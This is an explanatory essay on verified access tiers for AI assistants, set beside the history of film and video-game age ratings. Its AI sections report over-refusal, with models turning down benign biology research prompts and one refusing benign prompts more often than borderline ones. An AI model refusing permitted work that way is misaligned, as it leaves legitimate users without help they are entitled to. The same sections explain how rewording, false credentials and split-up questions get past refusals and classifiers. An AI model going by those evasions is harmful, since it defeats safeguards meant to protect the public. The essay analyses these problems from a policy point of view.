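# Graduated access tiers as an alternative to refusal in AI assistants

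## Why assistants refuse, and what a verified tier would change

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude answers requests with a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to carry on a conversation. The companies that sell assistants restrict what they answer. In a *refusal*, the model or a filter around it declines a request, whoever is asking. Under *graduated access*, the company sets up access tiers, and what users can get depends on their tier. *Verified access* is a tier that opens only after a check, made outside the conversation, of the person's identity, age, profession or organisation.

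Graduated access is an old idea outside computing. Cinemas turn children away from some films, and governments license the laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. AI companies adopted it recently. OpenAI runs a verified-access programme for cybersecurity work. According to its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic offers one model in two versions and gives only vetted organisations access to the less restricted one.

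A security engineer and a thief can ask an assistant the same question in the same words, and an assistant with no information about either must answer both or refuse both. Verifying users is attractive because it could let a company treat the two differently. Whether this works depends on who passes the check, who fails it, and what those who fail do next.

### How an assistant comes to refuse

Some refusals come from the model itself. Late in training, developers show it sample requests with approved responses, then reward it for responses that follow the company's content policy. For years that policy mostly divided requests into those to answer and those to decline. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how brittle this division could be. They gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical figures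 about setting off a firework compound from a distance. The model fully answered the one worded like an engineering exercise and refused outright the one that began "Tell me how to", so a user could change the outcome by rewording the request.

Companies therefore add classifiers, separate and usually smaller AI systems that flag or block risky requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for weapons-related subjects. A classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more. In one version, about a tenth of the traffic went on to this second check. Because a flag from the first classifier only triggers the second check, the first can flag exchanges on weaker evidence. The finished system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38%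 for its predecessor.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes a similar two-stage check. A fast classifier detects whether a conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a specially trained reasoning model places the answer in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, a monitor on the model's internal activity can also pause the text on the user's screen while a further check runs.

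Someone can spread a harmful project over many innocent-looking conversations, so OpenAI also reviews accounts that cross set risk thresholds, using automated systems and, in certain cases, human reviewers. It may then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, prompt the user to apply for trusted access, or ban the account. OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, more cautious refusal boundary, which it switches on for accounts it judges to be higher risk. This is already a kind of access tier, but it only reduces access, and OpenAI places users in it based on their behaviour, without requiring them to prove anything.

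### Dual use and jailbreaks

Knowledge or a tool is *dual use* when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating the components of a snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A student, a pharmacologist and a poisoner might all ask how such a venom works.

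A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model to provide what its safeguards are meant to block. The crudest kind is a lie about oneself. Suppose the person asking about venom adds, "I am a pharmacologist." The same message is helpful context if a pharmacologist wrote it and an attempted jailbreak if a poisoner did. Better classifiers do not help here, because the text does not show whether the claim is true.

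A company that can't verify who is asking can block fewer legitimate requests only by letting more harmful ones through. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the biology safeguards on OpenAI's Astra for the company. The safeguards stopped 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should stop, up from 66.2% for the previous model, but let through 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%. Anthropic was much more restrictive with Fable 5, launching it with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected this to frustrate honest users but did so because misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the classifier and cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, but professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

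A flag rate of 0.05% of all traffic understates the burden on honest users, because most people never ask about pathogens and the blocks fall on the few who do so for a living. *RefusalBench* (2026), which gave biological research prompts to a panel of current models, recorded outright refusals in 30.2% of trials. Three models refused more than half of the prompts deliberately written as legitimate research requests. One of them, GPT-5.5, refused benign prompts more often (57.9%) than borderline ones (51.9%), which is hard to justify by any sensible assessment of risk. OpenAI's own test of the thinking version of GPT-5.5 found needless refusals on only about 8% of benign biology prompts. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the two groups defined "benign" differently, and a working biologist's ordinary questions may be closer to those in *RefusalBench*.

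### From full answers to credentials

An assistant can answer a request in full, answer it in part, pass it to a weaker model, or refuse it. It can also make its answer depend on a credential.

Partial answers became a distinct training method with GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan and colleagues call them *safe completions*. The method assesses the answer the model is about to give rather than the intent behind the question. The model first learns to choose among a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative. If a user asks how car thieves work, the model may give a broad overview of commonly known methods. If the user says they intend harm, it declines to give even the overview.

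A second stage of training then scores the model's answers. Each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

*r = h × s*

Some made-up scores for a risky question show why it matters that helpfulness and safety are multiplied. A complete and dangerous answer gets 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A curt refusal gets 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.1. An overview that leaves out the dangerous steps gets 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.6, and training pushes the model towards it.

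The cleanest evidence comes from comparing two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. Safe-completion training thus mainly improved helpfulness, with safety about the same. GPT-5 beat o3 by a wider margin, but those two models differ in many ways besides safety training.

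Users also like partial answers. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated 3,840 exchanges while playing someone with a benign or malicious reason for asking. Partial answers cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals, and the assigned motive made almost no difference. People liked full answers best, even when their assigned motive was malicious. This result calls for caution because the participants were acting and their jobs didn't depend on the replies. The partial answers were also deliberately vague and gave no sign that anything was missing, whereas GPT-5's reply to the firework question stated plainly what it would not provide. A professional who gets a vague answer may not notice what was left out. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more conservative. It doesn't change which requests are refused, but steers refusals towards explanation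 and constructive alternatives.

*Fallback* means passing a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.2, an older model from Anthropic's Opus line answers in the same conversation, with a notice that the model has switched. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists Opus 5 as the substitute for biology and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The rationale is that the danger comes from what only the strongest model can do, so a weaker model can answer without helping an attacker much. This works only while the weaker model stays weak enough. Opus 5 needed no biology fallback, but its successor did because it was more capable, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5 or Opus 5.5* explains. Fallback only partly solves the problem for biologists, and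 Anthropic advises against using Fable models for professional biology research.

A company can use full answers, partial answers, fallback and refusal without knowing who the user is. It may also consider an account's past behaviour, but it does not have to. As a result, a pharmacologist and a poisoner get the same treatment, and the detail a partial answer omits is probably what the pharmacologist needed.

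Making the answer depend on a user's credentials gives the assistant information that is missing from the prompt. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts requests purely by content, but acknowledges that a single prompt often does not reveal how likely misuse is. It suggests adding levels of verification, from basic registration to the full identity checks that banks use.

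### The access-control design

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) offers the most explicit blueprint. It is a short conceptual proposal, and Wybitul did not build the system. Its running example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Both a vaccine researcher and someone hoping to get a virus past the immune system might ask it.

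Before launch, the company and outside experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk, and attach a check to each. In the biology example, basic knowledge is open to all. Protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR count as moderate risk and require proof of identity. Viral surface proteins count as high risk and require a biosafety certificate. When a question comes in, the system goes through these steps:

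1. The model starts to write an answer.
2. A classifier checks whether the answer belongs to one of the restricted categories.
3. If it does, the system looks up the user's credentials in the company's records.
4. With the right credential, the user gets the answer. Without it, the system withholds the answer and names the check that would unlock it.

If the classifier is unsure at the last step, the system can let the model finish while logging more and adding a safety review before the user sees anything.

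The classifier sorts answers into categories, and the system withholds those in restricted categories by default. Both choices are meant to address a known weakness of refusals, which is that a patient attacker can split a forbidden question into innocuous ones that a normal assistant would answer. Under this design, the answers to those innocuous questions also require a credential, provided the experts assigned them to a restricted category.

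Wybitul distinguishes two ways of using such a system, and they deserve different amounts of confidence. A company can require verification only for requests it would otherwise refuse. This leaves no honest user worse off, since anyone who dislikes the check can accept the refusal they would have had anyway. Wybitul calls this a strict improvement, provided the check deters the overwhelming majority of adversaries, and the claim depends almost entirely on that condition. Alternatively, a company can require verification for requests it now answers freely, which is necessary to stop the piecemeal attacker. Everyone who asks in good faith then loses the access they had without a check. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for pathogen biology would affect at most 0.85% of queries, based on a keyword search over the topics of a million Claude conversations. Here too, the share depends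 on whose queries are counted, and for a virologist it could be close to all of them.

An identity check costs under $2 per user, but it doesn't show what the user intends to do. Its main uses in the design are to discourage misuse and to leave a trail for investigators. A biosafety certificate provides more information, because an institution has vouched for the holder's competence, but a competent person may still intend harm.

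Wybitul leaves several problems unresolved. Some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that harmless work also needs, in which case no sorting will separate the two. Not every country issues the certificates, so the system could exclude real researchers because of where they live. Classifiers will put some harmless answers in restricted categories. Tying real names to sensitive questions creates a record that someone could leak or use for surveillance. No one had tested any of the candidate classifiers on sorting answers into risk categories. The paper says little about *diversion*, where people who were never granted restricted access get it through sharing, resale, theft or deceit, though OpenAI counts compromised trusted accounts among the threats it plans for.

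Wybitul thought the most robust option was to serve models with different knowledge to different users, but dismissed it as impractical to train and maintain. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) get close to the same effect with one model. They add small removable modules to the network, one for each sensitive field. During training, text labeled "virology" always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared core, so specialist knowledge collects in the module. The company can then switch the module off for users without permission.

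Researchers tested this method on a model of 800 million parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. With a module off, the model was about as weak in that field as one that had never read the specialist texts, and a short round of retraining helped it about as little. For five combinations of permissions, the method needed a fifth of the compute required to train five separate models. The separation became sharper as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

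A five-billion-parameter model is still small by commercial standards, and the test measured how well it predicts specialist text, which is quite different from helping someone build a weapon. The method also changes Wybitul's design by checking credentials before the model starts writing. The system doesn't need to classify answers as the model produces them, because someone already sorted the material when labelling the training data. However, this makes access control less precise, since a user without the virology permission loses the whole specialist field, including the harmless parts.

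*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes an even coarser gate, with tiers attached to whole systems according to their capability. Small teaching models would be open to everyone, and more powerful models would require identity checks and monitoring. This is simple to run, but it doesn't help people who need a powerful model for a harmless task and can't pass the check. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) divides the safeguards that any tiered scheme needs into identity checks, controls on what the model will do, and monitoring of use. Monitoring is easy to leave out of a design, but it is the remaining safeguard when someone with valid credentials misuses the model.

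### A cost model

A small calculation shows when a tier is worth having. All the figures in it are invented, and only the structure matters.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests for some restricted kind of help, 990 are legitimate and 10 are malicious. Answering a legitimate request does 1 unit of good, and answering a malicious one does 200 units of harm. Answering everyone yields 990 − 2,000 = −1,010, while refusing everyone yields 0. A verified tier that admits 60% of the legitimate requesters and 5% of the malicious ones would do 594 units of good and an expected 0.5 × 200 = 100 units of harm, for a net of +494.

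The table also shows results for a harm of 20,000 per malicious request, and for a partial answer worth half a unit to an honest user and nothing to a malicious one.

| Policy | Harm of 200 each | Harm of 20,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | −1,010 | −199,010 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Full answer for verified users, refusal for the rest | +494 | −9,406 |
| Partial answer for everyone | +495 | +495 |
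| Full answer for verified users, partial answer for the rest | +692 | −9,208 |

At a harm of 200, the tier beats blanket refusal as long as fewer than about 30% of malicious requesters get through (594 ÷ 2,000). At a harm of 20,000, that threshold falls to about 0.3%, so the same check with the same error rates is much better than refusal at the lower harm but much worse at the higher one.

Put generally, a tier does better than refusing everyone when

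*(share of honest admitted) ÷ (share of malicious admitted) > (total possible harm) ÷ (total possible benefit)*

The right-hand side is about 2 when the harm is 200, and about 202 when it is 20,000. A tier that admits 60% of legitimate users and 5% of malicious ones has a ratio of 12. At those admission rates, answering everyone is best if a malicious request does less than about 42 units of harm, and refusing everyone is best above about 1,188. The tier is best in between. Anthropic's decision to launch Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked makes sense if biology belongs in the right-hand column.

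Comparing verified access only with flat refusal overstates its benefit, because assistants can also give partial answers. In the left-hand column, the rows with partial answers show that giving everyone a decent partial answer does as well as verification, without requiring anyone to prove their identity. Adding a tier on top still helps, but the users it admits gain only the second half of the benefit, and its break-even point drops from admitting about 30% of malicious users to about 15%.

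The model also overstates the benefit of refusing. The zero for refusal in the table assumes that a refused request leads to no harm, but the person may jailbreak the assistant or get the same help elsewhere. To the extent that they can, refusing prevents less harm than the table suggests, and granting access through a tier adds less harm.

### Four tests

Four questions come out of this, and they apply to a cinema or a pharmacy as much as to a chatbot.

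A verified tier may not reach people with lawful and harmless purposes. They may fail to qualify, never hear of the scheme, or give up halfway through the form. If the tier is safe because hardly anyone is in it, it is close to a refusal for everyone left out.

The 5% figure measures how well the tier keeps out dangerous users, so it has to include diversion as well as people who deceive the verification check. How low it must be depends on the potential harm, so a rate that is tolerable in one field can be ruinous in another.

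The table leaves out the fees, delay, lost privacy and humiliation of wrongful rejection that verification can impose on honest users. If these burdens used up a tenth of the benefit, the tier's +494 would drop to about +435. Some of them also fall on people who apply and are rejected, and so get no benefit.

In the example, 396 legitimate requests and between 9 and 10 malicious ones remain outside the tier. Some of the people who made them will give up. Others will borrow a friend's access, try a jailbreak, or turn to a supplier that applies no restriction, which is called *displacement*. For AI, the alternative may be an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anybody can download and run without the developer's controls.

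## Film ratings in the United States and Britain

For more than thirty years, Hollywood either approved a film or did not, much as an AI assistant either answers a question or refuses it. Adults and children everywhere got the same version. Hollywood replaced this system with age ratings in 1968, and Britain created a separate tier for explicit videos in the 1980s. In both countries the top tier worked poorly, because adults were allowed to see more than businesses were willing or able to sell them.

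### From the Production Code to ratings

American film censorship began locally. Chicago's police set up a board in 1907, and over the next two decades more than a hundred cities and seven states followed. In 1915 the Supreme Court ruled that films were a business and not protected as free speech. The local boards disagreed, so studios had to cut several versions of the same film. To keep the federal government from censoring films too, the studios formed a trade association in 1922. It was called the MPAA from 1945 to 2019 and is now the Motion Picture Association (MPA).

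The association wrote its own rulebook, the Motion Picture Production Code, in 1930. According to the MPAA's *G Is for Golden* (2018), a history of the ratings, the Code had little force until 1934, when films began to need a certificate before release and violators faced a $25,000 fine. Film-makers could not show "lustful" kissing, ridicule the clergy or, under an early version, depict interracial relationships. They also had to avoid offending other countries, and the Code's chief enforcer, Joseph Breen, used this rule to stop several anti-Nazi films before the Second World War. Because there was only one kind of certificate, every film had to suit the most easily shocked audience.

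The Supreme Court reversed itself in 1952 and gave films free-speech protection. *Some Like It Hot* broke many of the Code's rules and was one of the biggest hits of 1959. Jack Valenti, who took over the association in 1966, was soon debating whether *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* could include the word "screw", and the parties settled on "hump the hostess". In November 1968 Valenti and the cinema owners' association introduced four ratings: G for general audiences, M for mature, R for restricted, and X. M later became PG. The association added PG-13 in 1984, after parents complained about a PG-rated Indiana Jones film in which a priest pulls a beating heart from a man's chest.

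### Who rates and who enforces

Under the MPA's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), the raters are parents with no other tie to the entertainment industry. Ordinary raters must have a child aged 5 to 15 when they join and can serve for at most seven years. The raters watch the finished film, and each one votes before any discussion. They then agree on a rating and a short description of the content that led to it. Their job is to estimate what most American parents would think, not to judge a film's quality or whether it would harm a child. A few rules tie specific content to a rating. Any drug use requires at least a PG-13, and a second use of one of the harsher sexual swearwords requires an R unless two-thirds of the raters decide otherwise.

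A company that dislikes its rating can cut the film and resubmit it, or appeal to a board made up mostly of cinema owners and distributors. The appeal succeeds only if two-thirds of the board find the rating "clearly erroneous". Companies outside the MPA may also release a film without a rating, which MPA members may not do in cinemas.

The American ratings have no legal force. Cinemas enforce them at the door, but did not agree to ask young people for photo identification until 1999, after the Columbine school shooting. The next year, the Federal Trade Commission began sending undercover shoppers to check on the cinemas.

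The R rating is a fairly generous form of verified access. Children under 17 can see the film if a parent or adult guardian comes with them, so an adult vouches for them in person. Under NC-17, which replaced X, nobody aged 17 or under can get in, even with a parent's approval. This is a little odd in a system whose stated purpose is to help parents decide.

### X and NC-17

The X rating was originally given to some films that were not pornographic, including *Midnight Cowboy*, which won three Academy Awards, and *A Clockwork Orange*. But the association had not trademarked the letter, so anyone could use it, and pornographers began printing it on their posters. By 1990 the association had replaced X with NC-17, which its rules now state does not mean "obscene" or "pornographic". It has also become more protective of its labels. In March 2026 CARA, the MPA's ratings arm, announced that Meta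 had accepted limits on using "PG-13" to describe Instagram accounts for teenagers.

Businesses remained wary of these films under the new name. Law Journal Newsletters (2011) reported that television advertisements for an NC-17 film generally could not run before 10 p.m., that print advertising was harder to place, and that some cinemas were reluctant to show such films. Broadcasters, publishers and cinema owners each chose these restrictions with their own customers in mind; the rating did not require them. Together, the restrictions made an NC-17 film hard to sell.

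The MPAA acknowledges that studios sometimes contract directors to deliver a film at a given rating, and that directors frequently make cuts to comply. It denies that a rating determines whether a film succeeds commercially, since every rating has had hits and flops. But its counts suggest that few companies want to release a film with the most restrictive rating. Of 29,791 ratings issued by September 2018, 17,202 (58%) were R and 524 (under 2%) were X or NC-17. Those figures include re-ratings, so some of the 524 may have reached cinemas as R-rated films after cuts.

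The raters gave *Blue Valentine* (2010), Derek Cianfrance's drama about a failing marriage, an NC-17. The usual response would have been to cut the film, but the distributor appealed, and in December 2010 the board voted to change the rating to R without cuts. The NC-17 would have kept 17-year-olds from seeing the film in a cinema even with both parents, but the R let them go alone and let much younger children go with an adult. Cianfrance praised the board for admitting a mistake but said this very rarely happened. The Parents Television Council, a campaign group, attacked the decision.

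CARA reported in October 2022 that the appeals board had split evenly over the NC-17 rating for *Infinity Pool*. The rating stood because overturning it required two-thirds of the votes.

In fifty years, companies appealed 428 ratings and won 165 times, close to two in five. Those appeals involved 1.4% of films, a low rate that the MPAA presents as a sign that the industry accepts its decisions. Appeals would also be rare if most companies cut their films to get an R instead of appealing.

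Adults can sometimes see the longer version later, because the MPA lets a distributor release a different cut, rated or unrated, after withdrawing the cinema version for a set period. This softens the effect of NC-17 for viewers at home but does not help a director who wanted that version shown in cinemas.

### Video nasties and R18

The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) has rated cinema films since 1912. Local councils hold the legal power over cinemas and usually follow the BBFC's ratings. Videotapes at first fell outside this arrangement. In the early 1980s, distributors released cheap, violent horror films on tape without submitting them to the BBFC, and campaigners led by Mary Whitehouse called them "video nasties". Prosecutors brought obscenity cases against people in the video trade, but this was a clumsy way to set a standard because a dealer might find out only in court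 whether a tape was legal.

Parliament responded with the Video Recordings Act 1984, which made classification compulsory for most videos. The Act made it a crime to supply an unclassified tape or to sell a classified one to a customer below the age on its certificate. American ratings have never had this kind of legal backing.

The Act also extended the R18 category to video. The category was for sexually explicit works that only licensed shops could sell, and only to adults. It resembled a proposal from the Williams Committee, which had reviewed the obscenity laws for the government in 1979. The committee wanted to confine pornography to adults-only shops and to prohibit only material whose making had harmed the people in it, including anything that involved children under 16. According to Petley's *The Censor and the State* (2000), Parliament adopted the restriction on sales without the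 freedom over content that was supposed to go with it. The BBFC still cut R18 tapes heavily and allowed no clear view of penetration.

The committee had also advised against special licences for the shops, because it expected councils to come under pressure to refuse them for reasons unrelated to planning. Parliament required licences anyway, and a council could turn down every applicant. The government had expected many shops when it devised R18, but by the late 1990s there were about 80 in the country, and one company owned roughly half of them.

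A distributor with an R18 tape could therefore reach very few customers, and could offer them little that an ordinary 18 certificate would not allow. The BBFC was already complaining in 1987 that the shortage of shops made the category unviable. According to BBFC figures from a decade later, quoted by Petley, 27 tapes had been classified R18 since 1996, while distributors had chosen to have 153 sex videos cut to an 18, removing ten and a half hours of footage in total.

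### The fight over R18, 1996 to 2000

People who wanted stronger material could buy it illegally. In 1990 the BBFC warned that explicit tapes from continental Europe would be sold under the counter, where nobody would separate loving sex from scenes that combined arousal with pain and humiliation. In 1996 a Home Office minister told the BBFC that its strict R18 rules had produced a flourishing black market, and that only more explicit films in the licensed shops would draw customers back. Even a police superintendent made much the same case for looser rules. These were officials' judgements, made without a count of the illegal trade.

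The BBFC loosened its rules for R18 in February 1997. Customs officers and the police objected, and so did Jack Straw, Home Secretary in the new Labour government. The old rules were back in force by November.

Part of the difficulty was that English law had two ways of dealing with obscenity. Juries rarely convicted anyone over videos of ordinary consenting sex, but magistrates could order the forfeiture of seized tapes without a jury, and they did so inconsistently. Straw told the BBFC to treat as obscene anything that magistrates had ordered forfeited, so in practice the strictest magistrates in the country set the limit for the whole adult tier.

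During the looser period, the BBFC had given an interim R18 to *Makin' Whoopee!*, a tape from the distributor Sheptonhurst, whose parent company owned about half the licensed shops. In April 1998 the BBFC demanded cuts, and Sheptonhurst appealed to the Video Appeals Committee, an independent tribunal set up under the Act. The committee passed the tape, judging it unlikely to "deprave or corrupt" the people likely to watch it. Wood explains in *The Video Appeals Committee* that the test depends on the likely audience, which for a tape in a sex shop means adults. Wood, a former deputy director of public prosecutions, chaired the committee's panel in the next and larger case.

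The BBFC relaxed its rules again in late 1998, but a new director, Robin Duval, tightened them again in January 1999. Sheptonhurst and another distributor appealed over seven more videos. This time the BBFC based its case on harm to children, because a 1994 amendment required it to have "special regard" to harm a video might do to likely viewers, including children.

In the England and Wales High Court case *R v Video Appeals Committee of British Board of Film Classification* (2000), the BBFC pointed to evidence that each title would sell about 10,000 copies, half of them to homes with children, and that almost all children could work a video recorder. A child psychiatrist described a patient who had been seriously damaged by finding such tapes. Nobody could say how many children would be affected or how badly, so the BBFC argued that it should refuse a certificate until somebody had measured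 the risk and shown it to be acceptable.

The committee rejected this in August 1999, by four votes to one. It agreed that some children would see the videos and that some would be harmed, but it thought this would happen rarely. It also held that society does not generally keep things from adults just because they could hurt a child who got hold of them. The BBFC challenged its own appeals body in court, and Mr Justice Hooper dismissed the challenge on 16 May 2000. He found that the law required the committee to weigh possible harm against other factors, and that it had done so. He said that refusing until the risk was known might be a reasonable policy, but it was not the only one.

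The dispute was about diversion, and neither side had a figure for it. The BBFC put the burden of proof on those who wanted to open the tier, while the committee in effect put it on those who wanted to keep it closed. The committee's approach is easier to defend for a sex film kept at home than it would be for instructions that could start an epidemic.

The BBFC did not appeal. BBC News reported that the board would pass the seven videos and consider similar ones for R18. According to Hansard (2000), Straw told Parliament that the ruling left him "extremely disappointed". He also published a consultation paper on protecting children from R18 tapes. The ruling changed what the licensed shops could sell but did not increase the number of shops.

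### Do the ratings do their job?

Both organisations can show strong public support. In a recent survey of 1,502 American parents, the MPA found that 91% considered its ratings helpful. The BBFC surveyed 2,000 British parents with streaming subscriptions in autumn 2025, and 73% trusted its ratings more than two alternatives. The organisations paid for these surveys, and results can depend on the survey method. In 2018, 89% of American parents surveyed online called the ratings useful, compared with 76% of those surveyed by telephone, which is still high. The surveys also covered only parents, who gain from clear labels and lose very little when an adult film disappears from cinemas.

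Critics have long complained that American film ratings are decided in secret, and the 2006 documentary *This Film Is Not Yet Rated* takes up that complaint. The American association keeps the names of most raters private and every ballot confidential. It says this protects raters from lobbying, which is a fair reason to withhold names but a weaker one to withhold the votes and reasons behind a contested NC-17. The BBFC used to be secretive too. It ran its 1997 experiment without consulting anyone outside and first published written guidelines in 1998. It now revises them every four or five years after a public consultation, most recently with 12,000 people.

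Critics also say that American raters are harder on sex than on violence. Senators John McCain and Joe Lieberman complained in 1999 that very explicit sex earned an NC-17 while comparable violence hardly ever did. The association responds that parents feel the same way. In its 2018 survey, 79% were very or extremely concerned about graphic sex scenes and 60% about graphic violence. More recently, PSB Insights' *Parents’ views on movie ratings* found that 49% of parents were concerned about graphic violence and 71% about depictions of sexual assault. This is a good defence of a label meant for parents, but it is less convincing for NC-17, where parents' feelings about what children should watch end up limiting what adults can find at a cinema.

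Rating standards also change over time. Dan Romer of the Annenberg Public Policy Center observed in 2014 that violence which once earned an R had become acceptable for anyone over 12. The association replies that its job is to reflect parents' standards, which change. Public opinion can also become less permissive. The BBFC's *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences* reports that its 2023 consultation found people more worried about violence than before. A parent can use ratings to compare two films from the same year, but a PG-13 film from 1990 may differ in content from one released today.

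The best argument for ratings is that they replaced bans. The last American state censorship board closed in 1981 and the last city board in 1993, and film-makers no longer need an official's permission to show an adulterous couple or a wicked priest. The Supreme Court had already restricted the boards in 1965, so ratings were only part of the reason, but they gave politicians an alternative to censorship.

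The argument is much weaker at the top of the scale. American directors cut their films to an R because an NC-17 was so hard to sell, although film-makers are formally free, as the MPAA says, to put whatever they want into their films. British distributors cut theirs to an 18 because hardly any shops could stock an R18, although the law allowed adults to buy R18 tapes throughout the 1990s. If distributors will not carry a tier, its material is effectively banned without anyone announcing a ban. An AI company could produce the same effect by leaving its verified tier out of the products that professionals use.

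## Video game ratings and Australia's missing adult category

American video games got age ratings in 1994, after politicians threatened to regulate them, and games with the top rating soon became as hard to sell as NC-17 films. Until 2013, Australia had an adult rating for films but not for games, so its Classification Board, the government body that rates both, had to ban adult games or put them in a lower category.

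### How American games got their ratings

When the fighting game *Mortal Kombat* reached home consoles in September 1993, Nintendo's version had no red blood, while its rival Sega kept the blood and relied on age labels. Sega had asked Jack Valenti to let it use the film ratings, and when he refused, it set up its own. Sega's former president thought the bloody version outsold Nintendo's five to one, according to Harris (2019), *Prologue and Part 1* of an oral history for the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which now rates American games.

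Senator Joseph Lieberman held a hearing on video games on 9 December 1993. One games executive remembers Sega and Nintendo spending an hour arguing over whose games were worse. A week later, the toy chain Toys "R" Us stopped selling *Night Trap*, a Sega game in which attackers stalk a sorority house. According to Mental Floss, Lieberman urged the companies to adopt ratings and threatened government oversight if they did not. The industry's trade association founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) the following year.

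The ESRB's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that raters do not play the games they rate because some games take more than 50 hours and unfold differently for each player. According to the ESRB's *Ratings Process*, the publisher of a boxed game instead fills in a questionnaire and sends a video of typical play, including the most extreme content. At least three trained raters watch the video and recommend a rating, and a publisher that dislikes the result can change the game and resubmit it. Because raters rely on the publisher's material, the rating depends heavily on the publisher's honesty. Staff play some games after release, and the ESRB can fine a publisher up to $1 million for hiding content. Games sold only as downloads are rated automatically from a questionnaire the developer fills in.

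### Adults Only

The ESRB's two highest ratings are Mature (M), for players aged 17 and over, and Adults Only (AO), for those aged 18 and over. The system is voluntary, but Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo all require a rating and forbid AO games on their consoles, as GameSpot's *Hatred Rated Adults Only in North America* reported in 2015. When the violent game *Manhunt 2* got an AO in 2007, its publisher could not release it with that rating on the consoles it was made for. Some major shops also refuse to stock AO games. The ESRB has given the rating to only about 25 released games, most of them pornographic.

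*Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* shows what a change in rating from M to AO can cost. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, described the events in its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006). The game's discs contained a disabled interactive sex scene and images of nude characters. Rockstar Games, the developer, and Take-Two, the publisher, did not tell the ESRB about this content, and the ESRB's published rules did not then require them to disclose it. The ESRB rated the game M, and the PlayStation 2 version went on sale in October 2004.

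The PC version followed on 7 June 2005. Two days later, enthusiasts posted a program called Hot Coffee that switched the sex scene back on. The ESRB revoked the M rating on 20 July. The companies accepted an AO rating, agreed to relabel or recall all existing stock, and offered a patch that disabled the scene again. Most retailers decided not to sell the relabelled game. In September the companies released a version without the scene, rated M. According to the FTC, Take-Two put the cost of returns at $24.5 million. The FTC accused both companies of deceiving consumers and settled with them in 2006.

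The new rating formally excluded only 17-year-olds, but it led stores to stop selling the game to adults too. The raters had judged the game as people normally played it, although every disc also contained the locked scene. The ESRB now requires publishers to disclose locked content if it could affect the rating. A language model trained to refuse a question raises a similar problem, because it may still contain the answer, and a jailbreak can bring it out.

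### Undercover shoppers

An age label keeps underage buyers out only if someone checks ages at the till. From 2000, the FTC sent unaccompanied children aged 13 to 16 to shops and cinemas to see what they could buy. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, using figures from FTC (2007, 2008) and the agency's later releases.

| Survey | M-rated games | R-rated cinema tickets | R-rated DVDs |
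|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% | 46% | – |
| 2001 | 78% | 48% | – |
| 2003 | 69% | 36% | 81% |
| 2006 | 42% | 39% | 71% |
| 2008 | 20% | 35% | about half |
| 2009 | 20% | 28% | 54% |
| 2010–11 | 13% | 33% | 38% |
| 2012 | 13% | 24% | 30% |

Game shops started far behind cinemas at refusing underage customers but had overtaken them by 2008, partly because more staff began to ask customers' ages. In 2000, 15% of the young shoppers trying to buy games reported that a clerk had asked their age; by the winter of 2005–06, 50% did. In that winter's FTC survey of 406 stores, national retailers sold to 35% of the children, while local and regional ones sold to 63%. By 2010 the FTC was testing only national and regional chains, so the drop in sales from 42% to 13% probably overstates the improvement across the whole trade. Even so, 13% is well below the 35% for national retailers alone in 2005–06.

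The same shop could enforce age ratings strictly for one product and loosely for another. The FTC reported that in 2012 the retailer Target turned away all 37 children who tried to buy an M-rated game, but sold R-rated DVDs to 51% of those who asked. Both ratings use the same age limit, so the difference must lie in how Target enforced it at the checkout. The FTC published results for each chain, which may have embarrassed some companies into improving, though the surveys can't distinguish this effect from that of political pressure or the shops' own efforts.

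The ESRB still cites the 2012 finding that shops stopped 87% of unaccompanied children as evidence that its ratings work. The finding is little evidence about downloads, where there is no clerk, and none about children who get a game from a parent or an older brother. Letting 13% through is tolerable for a violent game, but far too much for the most dangerous material in the earlier cost model, where a tier had to admit fewer than about 0.3% of malicious users to beat refusal.

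### Labels and forbidden fruit

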